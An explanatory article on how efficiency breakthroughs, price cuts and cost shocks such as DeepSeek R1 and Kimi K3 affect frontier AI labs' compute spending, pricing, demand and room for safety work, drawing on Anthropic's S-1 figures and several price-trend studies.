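# How efficiency breakthroughs and cost shocks affect frontier AI labs' investment and safety priorities

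## What frontier labs spend money on, and what a cost shock is

A frontier lab is a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. A very large share of their spending goes on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity they use to train, study and run models. A given level of AI performance gets cheaper every year, and developers and investors plan on that. A cost shock occurs when the cost or price of AI moves much further than they expected. The most famous one followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models and, by DeepSeek's own account, cost far less to train.

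Cost shocks affect safety because labs pay for safety work out of the same budget as everything else, and often do it on the same chips. Safety work here means alignment research (getting a model to do what its developers intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, monitoring and security against serious harm. A fall in costs could leave a lab with more to spend on safety work. It could also help rivals catch up and push the lab to release models sooner and test them less.

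### Training, inference and tokens

A language model is a very large network of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs text and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that the data, specialists and compute for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some published training costs look far lower because they cover only the final run, which produced the released model, and leave out earlier experiments, staff and hardware purchases.

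Inference is running the finished model for users. The model reads and writes tokens, which are mostly fragments of words, and business customers commonly pay a token price per million of them. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives OpenAI's June 2026 token price for its GPT-5.6 Sol model as $5 per million read and $30 per million written. The inference cost is what OpenAI itself pays to produce those tokens, and either figure can change without the other.

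*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a marginal cost that recurs with every request. This is right for a single model, but a lab's training costs also recur because it needs a steady supply of stronger models to attract customers.

Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and sells access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, though the training data and code may stay secret. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Banca d'Italia, explains in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that once weights are public, no single vendor sets the price of using the model, and the cost of renting chips puts a ceiling on that price. The developer also cannot recall the weights after publishing them. The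 *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them.

Whether a lab owns or rents its chips determines how the expense appears in its accounts. Google and Meta mostly own theirs, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buying a data centre is capital expenditure, spending on a long-lived asset whose cost the owner spreads over several years, while rent is a running cost. Labs that rent also sign compute commitments, contracts to pay for capacity in future years, often regardless of their revenue. Anthropic's commitments and leases had reached about $895 billion by November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

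### One pool of compute, three uses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public. In the first six months of 2026, it earned about $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, on compute and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express (2026). A year earlier, that spending was 201% of revenue. The ratio fell because revenue grew fourteenfold while spending nearly quadrupled.

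Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year after its other costs. Its net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) explains.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the compute bill as follows. The figures for free access and research are Tom's Hardware's own estimates.

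| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

So Anthropic spent about two thirds of its compute money that half-year on things it did not sell. This is hard to reconcile with an estimate that *AI Token Futures Market* attributes to Epoch AI, that inference took over 60% of computation at the major providers by early 2025. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since some of Anthropic's internal use is also inference, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on any single ratio for the whole industry.

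Three uses compete for this compute: serving customers, capability research (the experiments and training runs behind the next, stronger model), and safety research. Safety research needs compute because testers have to run a model many times to learn whether it would help someone build a weapon, and interpretability researchers record and analyse what happens inside the network. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, named the first two uses when Anthropic (2026) announced new capacity from Google and Broadcom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised continued investment in safety, alignment and interpretability when the company's shares began trading in November, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports.

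The breakdown has no line for safety research. Most of that spending is presumably part of the $5.93 billion, mixed with capability research. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

Sharing matters most when compute is short, and Anthropic told investors that customers want more than it can supply. On the first-half figures, it had about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of compute spent on paying customers. The next dollar might well earn less than this average, but the figure gives an idea of the revenue a lab forgoes when it keeps a chip for either kind of research. In a lab with idle chips, an experiment would cost little more than the electricity.

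### Four events that look alike

Headlines about cheaper AI can refer to quite different events. Some bookkeeping helps to keep them apart. Over any period a lab's operating surplus is roughly

*surplus = p × q − w × (a × q + T + S) − F*

where *p* is the token price, *q* the number of tokens sold, *w* the price the lab pays for a unit of compute, and *a* the units of compute it takes to produce a token. *T* and *S* are the units that go to capability research and safety research, and *F* is everything else, from salaries to the fees of cloud companies that resell the model.

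An algorithmic breakthrough lowers *a* and can also lower the *T* that a given capability requires. Investors who sold chip shares after DeepSeek released R1 thought it was such a breakthrough. If DeepSeek had found a much cheaper way to train and run a strong model, analysts' forecasts of chip demand were too high. Once a method is published, the inventor's rivals can soon make the same saving.

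A change in hardware or rental prices changes *w* but not the algorithms. Epoch AI found that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, but that the hourly rent of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much. In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for donations. The nine-month figures in Financial Express imply that Anthropic spent roughly $9.8 billion on compute in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half, so the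 loss also reflects greater volume, not just higher rent.

A rival's price cut puts downward pressure on *p*. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens read and from $6 to $1.20 per million written. Woolf reads OpenAI's own chart as showing that, without the cut, Luna would have offered less quality for the money than a DeepSeek model. Competitors must then match the price or lose customers, even if their own costs have not changed. Anthropic reported that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that pressure from cheaper rivals may explain this.

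Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab's price cut reflects lower costs or a thinner margin. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced cheaper models and cited efficiency. OpenAI attributed a 50% cut to better inference infrastructure and better caching (the reuse of earlier computation). The Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Yapay zekâda fiyat yarışı kızıştı* reports that Anthropic lowered the token prices of Claude Opus 5.5 by 20% but estimated the saving on a typical job at about 40%, because the model used fewer tokens and less computation and the price of cached text fell further. Anthropic also claimed to have preserved its margins.

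Another capable supplier can threaten *q* even with little or no discount. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a near-frontier model, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Those prices are 40% to 50% below GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 used many more tokens to reach an answer, so a standard set of evaluations cost only 29% less to run on it. Taboga concludes from the pattern of share-price losses that R1 was news about the cost of producing AI, while K3 was news about the number of firms able to produce it. He warns that earnings season overlapped both releases and a war overlapped the second, so his reading is plausible but unproven. Moonshot also had to pause new subscriptions when demand exceeded what its chips could serve, which showed that running a service takes more than good weights.

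Anthropic's first-half figures show roughly how much the effects of the four events differ. If nothing else had changed, halving the compute per token would have saved about $1.2 billion on serving paying customers, and halving the price of all compute would have saved $4.5 billion. Halving every price Anthropic charged would have removed $8.1 billion of revenue, and losing a tenth of its business to a newcomer would have removed $1.6 billion while freeing only $0.24 billion of compute. In practice, customers would buy more at lower prices, and long contracts would delay any saving on rent. But a lab that gains from one sort of "cheaper AI" can lose badly from another, and R1 brought several at once: new methods, open weights, very low token prices and a supplier few investors had been watching.

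### Expected declines and surprises

Steep price falls are normal in this industry. The French article *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* (2026) reports Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 today will cost $5.30 in three months and about $0.80 in a year. A competitor that offers it at half price next quarter is only keeping up with the trend, while one that offers it for 50 cents is about eleven months ahead.

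Only the second competitor gives anyone a reason to change plans. A lab that expects the trend has already allowed for it in its prices, budget and capacity orders, and investors have allowed for it in the share price. The size of a shock is therefore the difference between the outcome and the forecast. By this measure, a price that stays flat for a year can be a shock, and so can demand that grows more slowly than planned. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue depended on how much customers used its models, while it books much of its capacity years ahead. Amodei said in early 2026 that if growth came in at five times a year instead of ten, "then you go bankrupt" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, 2026).

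Researchers can't observe expectations directly, so they infer them from share prices, analysts' forecasts and signed contracts. But engineers may have expected a change that surprised investors. Costs also fall unevenly. In the same Epoch AI estimates, they fall by about 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a new level of performance and by about 32% a quarter later on, so a fall far above the average may be ordinary for a new capability.

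### From cost to safety

A cost shock can affect safety work through a chain of effects. A change in cost affects how much AI people buy, and so the total spending on it. Expected spending affects what investors think AI companies are worth, which affects how much money labs can raise and how many data centres they and their suppliers build. That investment, together with cheaper capability, affects how close the competitors are and how fast each feels it must move. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this pace can create pressure to put speed before risk management. Any of these links can fail. Customers may buy so much more that total spending rises when prices fall, share prices may drop and recover before anyone cancels a data centre, and contracts may hold investment in place for years. A lab under pressure may also slow down anyway. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic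 delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect its technology better against theft, while customers were asking for more than it could serve.

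## How training and running models gets cheaper, and how the savings are measured

DeepSeek made R1 by taking DeepSeek-V3, a general language model it released in December 2024, and training it further to reason at length before answering. Its technical reports on the two models are more detailed than is usual in the industry, so outsiders can see where the savings came from and check some of the arithmetic.

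### How DeepSeek saved computation

V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to Epoch AI, most of V3's layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Each of these layers also has one shared expert that handles every token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the total used at 37 billion parameters per token.

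Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 18 times as many for the same text. Inference also takes less computation because each token uses only the active parameters, but it doesn't take less memory, since the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters for the router to choose from. The experts are also spread across different chips, which brings the ratio of computation to communication to about one to one, according to the report. DeepSeek's engineers had to rearrange the work so that chips could calculate and communicate at the same time.

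Compressed attention memory mainly cuts the cost of inference. As a model writes, it refers back to earlier tokens, using stored sets of numbers called keys and values for each one. This store grows with the conversation and fills up the chips' memory. V3 keeps a short compressed version and works out the keys and values from it when needed. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a newsletter of the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the memory saving at about 93.3% compared with standard attention. In exchange, V3 does more arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that attention takes about as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once a conversation passes 5,000 tokens in V3, compared with around 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

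Low-precision training makes each calculation cheaper. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the more common 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. Rounding errors can build up at lower precision, so DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, to keep one extreme value from making the rest less accurate, and kept sensitive parts such as attention and the router at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Patel and colleagues say that leading American labs had been training this way for some time.

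R1 added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever succeeded. To judge an attempt, the algorithm needs a baseline for how well the model would normally do. The standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets it from a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the model in training. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does without the second network. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model answers each question 16 times and the algorithm compares each answer with the group:

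*advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation*

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. For reasoning problems, simple programs check the maths or run the code, so DeepSeek did not need to train a separate model to assign rewards either.

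GRPO lowers the cost of training but doesn't clearly produce a better model. In DeepSeek's own comparison on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly matched it after careful tuning. Reinforcement learning also made each answer more expensive, because answers grew far longer. This happened with R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, as its score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

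### What the $5.6 million paid for

The two reports give these costs, in hours of work by a single Nvidia H800 chip:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
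| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: further training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Together the final runs behind R1 come to about $5.9 million. This total is based on an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, although DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. Like other final-run figures, the V3 total leaves out earlier research, experiments and salaries. R1's $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3, on which R1 was built, and of preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters. V3's small post-training cost is also incomplete, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier R1-series model, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model.

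Outside checks support the V3 figure for what it covers. Using the model's architecture and the amount of training data, Epoch AI calculated that the reported hours imply the chips ran at only about 23% of their theoretical speed. This is unremarkable, and Epoch AI wrote that the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general scaling formulas and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It priced them at only $2.9 million, so its dollar estimate differs from DeepSeek's mainly because it used a lower price per chip-hour.

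Epoch AI's estimate for R1 was less accurate. The original paper gave no training cost, and Epoch AI estimated about $1 million, over three times the figure DeepSeek disclosed in a later version. Epoch AI had guessed that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, but the actual numbers were 32 and 16.

Patel and colleagues arrived at far larger sums. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and they estimated about $1.6 billion of capital expenditure on servers plus $944 million to operate them. They called the "$6M" headline wrong and likened it to quoting one part in a bill of materials as the price of the product. But their totals cover roughly 50,000 chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, which also uses them for trading. Like the $5.6 million figure, these totals are therefore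 not the cost of R1. They also suspected that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because the number would reveal a bigger fleet. DeepSeek eventually reported using 512 chips for about 12 days, although nobody outside the company has audited that figure.

The small figure is more useful for estimating what a competitor needs to copy a published method, which is enough money for the final run, some failed attempts and good engineers. A company that wants to invent the next method needs something closer to the fleet, which the large figure covers.

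Confusing the two makes DeepSeek look more exceptional than it was. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) repeated a claim that V3 cost one fiftieth as much as comparable models. Taboga compares V3's figure with Stanford University estimates of the compute cost of earlier training runs: $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These are 14 to 34 times V3's cost. Patel and colleagues say that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closer match for V3 in age and ability, cost tens of millions of dollars, which would make the ratio nearer to ten than to fifty.

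DeepSeek launched R1 at $0.55 per million tokens read and $2.19 per million written, against $15 and $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI attributed most of this gap to OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's thin ones, and Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. If they are right, the difference in efficiency is much smaller than the 27-fold difference in price.

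### Why the measured trends disagree

Whether R1 was a surprise depends on how fast costs were already falling. Published estimates range from no clear decline to a 900-fold drop per year, mostly because they measure different things.

Studies of algorithmic efficiency measure how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Epoch AI has published estimates of roughly threefold and sixfold a year, while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimated 16- to 60-fold. These researchers do not all count the same things as algorithmic progress. Better training data and distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) both reduce the computation a developer needs, but distillation only helps developers who are behind someone else. A study that tracks how much computation latecomers need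 to reach an old level of performance can therefore find a much faster fall than one that tracks improvements in the training method itself.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how fast inference prices fell for open-weight models, where competition between hosts should keep margins thin. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the paper finds a remaining decline of about threefold a year.

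Token prices have fallen faster than that. The usual method is to pick a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI found a median fall of about 50-fold a year across benchmarks and scores, with a range from nine-fold to 900-fold. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a well-known example from Stanford's AI Index, in which the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. These rates include the effects of price wars and thinner margins as well as engineering.

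A buyer who uses many kinds of models will see a much slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matches 21,024 list prices to a scale of model capability built from benchmark scores. Individual models' prices fell only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because labs tend to release a better model at a similar price instead of discounting the old one. The paper's main index, which holds capability constant across models, fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. Half of that decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

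Zhu's 40% and Epoch AI's 50-fold estimates can both be accurate because Zhu's covers list prices across the whole market over a recent period, while Epoch AI's covers the cheapest way to reach a fixed score and includes the very steep falls of 2023 and 2024. But Zhu's estimate is fragile. Six of the benchmarks that anchor his capability scale show signs that their questions leaked into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of his three ways of handling measurement error it lowered the estimated annual rate by at least 0.40 log points, against a main estimate of 0.51.

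The average price customers pay also differs from list prices. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, according to data from the spending platform Ramp, the effective price American businesses pay had fallen 41% from its March peak, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. Over the last few weeks of that period, frontier models' share of usage dropped from about 53% to 45%. This average falls when customers switch to weaker models, even if no lab cuts its prices.

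The choice of measure greatly affects economic statistics. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI compute grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000% a year. These estimates imply that the price of a unit of quality-adjusted output fell by about 89% a year. If the price had fallen by 40% a year instead, the same growth in spending would mean that output grew by about 300% a year.

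### From tokens to tasks

These token prices don't measure the cost of completing a task, because models differ in how many tokens they use. To estimate that cost, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score on tests of science, maths and programming fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. They give three reasons why their estimate is lower than those of the token-price studies: it includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leaves out the early years of very fast decline, and covers many more models per benchmark. The rate of decline also varied widely by score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year at the highest scores and only 1.7-fold at the lowest.

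Over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose three- to 18-fold a year, because frontier models got bigger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per question. A customer content with last year's quality therefore paid far less, but one who always wanted the best model could easily pay more.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline. This is weak evidence that prices had stopped falling, because his token counts came from a single point in time, July or August 2026, and he had to apply them to every earlier month. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls thirteenfold a year, and he says the data cannot test that estimate.

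Kimi K3 is a good example of how token prices mislead. It charged half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol per token written, but it wrote about 130 million tokens to complete the evaluations in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests that an independent firm runs, when the median for other models was about 63 million. At $15 per million, those tokens account for about $1,950 of its total bill of $2,437. Taboga compares the total with those of five rivals:

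| Model | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the whole test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6 | $640 |

The models rank differently by token price than by the cost of testing them. Opus 4.8 has a lower token price than Sol but cost more to test, while Grok 4.5 cost less to test than GLM-5.2 despite a higher price per output token. K3 was cheap compared with its closest rivals but cost more than three times as much as Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2, which were somewhat less capable. It was also the slowest of the six, at 33 tokens a second compared with 69 for Sol.

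K3's advantage can become a disadvantage on other tasks. According to the newsletter The Signal, the research company AlphaSense ran 246 financial-analysis tasks and found that Sol and Opus 4.8 both did better work than K3, Sol for about 13% less money and Opus 4.8 for roughly half of K3's total cost. This is a secondhand account of one company's test, but it gives buyers a reason to price their own work before trusting anyone's benchmark costs.

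### Judging a release against the trend

A fair comparison starts with the cheapest earlier model that performs as well on the same tasks. Suppose the new model costs *k* times less. If costs normally fall *g*-fold a year, the trend would take

*m = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)*

months to produce that saving. The release beats the trend if fewer than *m* months have passed since the earlier model came out. The rate has to match the quantity, so a training cost calls for a rate of algorithmic efficiency and a task cost for a rate per task.

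DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost about 14 times less than Stanford's estimate for GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier. If costs fall threefold a year, a saving of that size takes 29 months, and if they fall sixfold, it takes about 18. V3 was therefore eight months ahead of the slower trend and three months behind the faster one. V3 was also a better model than GPT-4, so the comparison understates the efficiency gain, but some of the saving came from cheaper chips. It looks like a strong result within the normal range. Epoch AI's best guess at the time was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American labs in software efficiency by about six months.

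R1's token price was much further below the trend. It was 27 times lower than o1-preview's after about four months, a drop that would take ten months even if prices fell 50-fold a year. But o1-preview may be the wrong comparison. Patel and colleagues point out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1, and that it beat R1 on the benchmarks Google reported. There were only three of these, so the two models may not have been equally capable. If they were, R1's price did not beat the trend, and people were surprised because it came from a small Chinese company that released the model's weights for free.

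K3 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index and cost 35% less to test. If the cost of a given level of performance falls thirteenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, a 35% drop takes two months. At fivefold a year, the slow end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, it takes a little over three.

The accuracy of such a calculation depends on the price used, and launch prices may not last. The Signal reports that Google introduced Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 at half the price it had already announced for January 2027. In the same month, DeepSeek raised the price of its V4-Pro model soon after launch, from $0.87 per million output tokens to $1.98, or $3.96 at peak hours. An open-weight model's low price probably reflects a low cost if several independent hosts keep selling the model at the developer's price for months.

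## Whether cheaper AI raises or lowers total spending on it

Customers' total spending on AI is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens they buy. A price cut normally raises the quantity, so total spending can go either way. Economists describe how strongly buyers respond with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. If the elasticity has a constant value *ε*, then

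*q = A × p^(−ε)*, and so *spending = p × q = A × p^(1 − ε)*

where *A* covers everything apart from price that affects demand, such as the number of customers and the quality of the models. Above an elasticity of 1, a lower price raises spending. Below 1 it reduces spending, and at exactly 1 spending stays the same.

Suppose the token price falls by 40%. Customers must then buy 67% more tokens to spend as much as before, since 1 / 0.6 is about 1.67. Whether they do depends on the elasticity:

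| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +50% | −10% |
| 1.0 | +67% | no change |
| 1.2 | +85% | +11% |

Larger price cuts require far larger increases in usage to keep revenue from falling. After OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, customers had to use five times as many tokens for Luna's revenue to stay the same.

The best-known argument that demand responds strongly to lower prices comes from the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he expected more efficient engines to use up Britain's coal sooner, because cheaper power would lead people to run more machines for longer. This is now called the Jevons paradox. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!"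 after R1 sent American technology shares down.

Jevons described an extreme case. In most markets, extra use cancels only part of the saving, which economists call a rebound effect. Mint's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* cites American drivers, who travel further when their cars use less fuel. The paradox did hold for artificial light. A modern LED gives up to 110 lumens per watt, against about 0.06 for a Babylonian oil lamp, and people responded by lighting whole cities.

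### Tokens, dollars and chips

Jevons wrote about tons of coal, and the nearest equivalent in AI is compute. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that investors care about dollars instead. The most widely quoted growth figures count tokens. These three quantities can move in different directions.

Serving customers takes *a × q* units of compute, where *a* is again the compute per token. If a lab's engineers cut *a* by 40% and the lab lowers its price by the same proportion, compute use follows the same rule as spending and rises only if the elasticity is above 1. If the lab instead cuts its price by 40% only to match a rival, each token still takes as much compute as before. At an elasticity of 0.8, the lab then needs 50% more compute and earns 10% less revenue, so a price war can increase chip sales while hurting the labs. If the lab becomes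 more efficient but keeps its price unchanged, customers have no reason to buy more, and compute use falls by 40%.

Flat subscriptions further weaken the link between token use and spending, because an extra token costs the subscriber nothing until a usage limit applies. SpaceX's Grok Bot, a subscription service that gives each AI agent its own cloud computer, grew from fewer than 100,000 daily users to more than 600,000 in about two months, by outside estimates. Elon Musk then wrote that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

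Tokens are also a poor measure of how much work customers get done. Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It’s more expensive than ever* estimates that a simple chatbot question takes 50 to 500 tokens, while a multi-step job by an agent (a model that carries out a series of actions on its own) takes 100,000 to more than a million. A customer who gives a question to an agent instead of a chatbot can therefore use at least 200 times as many tokens to get one answer.

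### Growth after R1

AI use grew rapidly after R1's release. Taboga uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Its traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64% to 23%, but their volume still grew nearly fortyfold. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had revenue of $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice".

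Spending also grew, though much less than token use. Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, says in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026) that traffic had reached 164 trillion tokens a week by late September 2026, while the average price fell from $0.77 to $0.14 per million. Multiplying traffic by price gives customer spending of $23 million a week, up from about $0.4 million. If the lower price had caused all the growth in tokens, the elasticity would be about 3.4.

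The fall in price almost certainly did not cause all of the growth in token use. OpenRouter also attracted new customers, models became more useful, and agents began to use far more tokens per job, all of which raise *A* in the formula above. The timing is also evidence against price as the only cause. According to udn's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), a Taiwanese retelling of a MarketWatch report, token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold during 2026 and spending grew 7.6-fold. This implies that the average price fell by about 83% in 2026, which is roughly the whole decline since January 2025, so OpenRouter's traffic grew fourteenfold in 2025 with little change in the average price. Customers were probably getting better models for the same money that year, so a price adjusted for quality would have fallen, but these totals are not enough to estimate an elasticity.

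Nvidia's revenue is also weak evidence about elasticity, because its customers buy chips for training as well as inference and order according to the demand they expect. But the figures do rule out the fear that moved markets in January 2025, that efficient models would soon reduce chipmakers' sales.

Studies of individual models found much weaker responses to price. Tunguz (2025) quotes research from that year in which OpenRouter described price elasticity as weak because open models that cost 10 to 100 times less held only 22–25% of the market. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi ran regressions on OpenRouter data and found an elasticity of almost exactly one. At that value, a lab that cuts its price sells more tokens and earns about the same revenue. But these studies measure how customers respond when one model is cheaper than another, and customers could respond quite differently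 when all models get cheaper together.

### The price war of 2026

OpenAI made its July cuts three weeks after launching the models. It cut the price of Luna by 80% and the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents both cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were pressuring OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. In September both labs lowered the prices of newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Fable 5.1.

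A discount on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August came close to a natural experiment, because it applied to Terra and Luna while OpenAI's strongest model, Sol, stayed at list price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of Sol rose 1.1-fold. Increases that large would have raised OpenAI's revenue from Terra unless the discount was over 82%, and from Luna unless it was over 93%. Nearly a third of those who tried a discounted model kept using one.

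But OpenAI took most of its added market share from other labs, so the discount is weak evidence on whether total spending rises. Suppose two labs each sell 50 tokens at $1. One cuts its price to $0.60 and doubles its sales to 100 tokens, taking 35 of them from its rival. Its revenue rises from $50 to $60, while the rival's falls to $15. Customers' total spending falls from $100 to $75, although they use 15% more tokens. The rival then has a strong reason to cut its own price, and if it does, the first lab loses much of what it gained.

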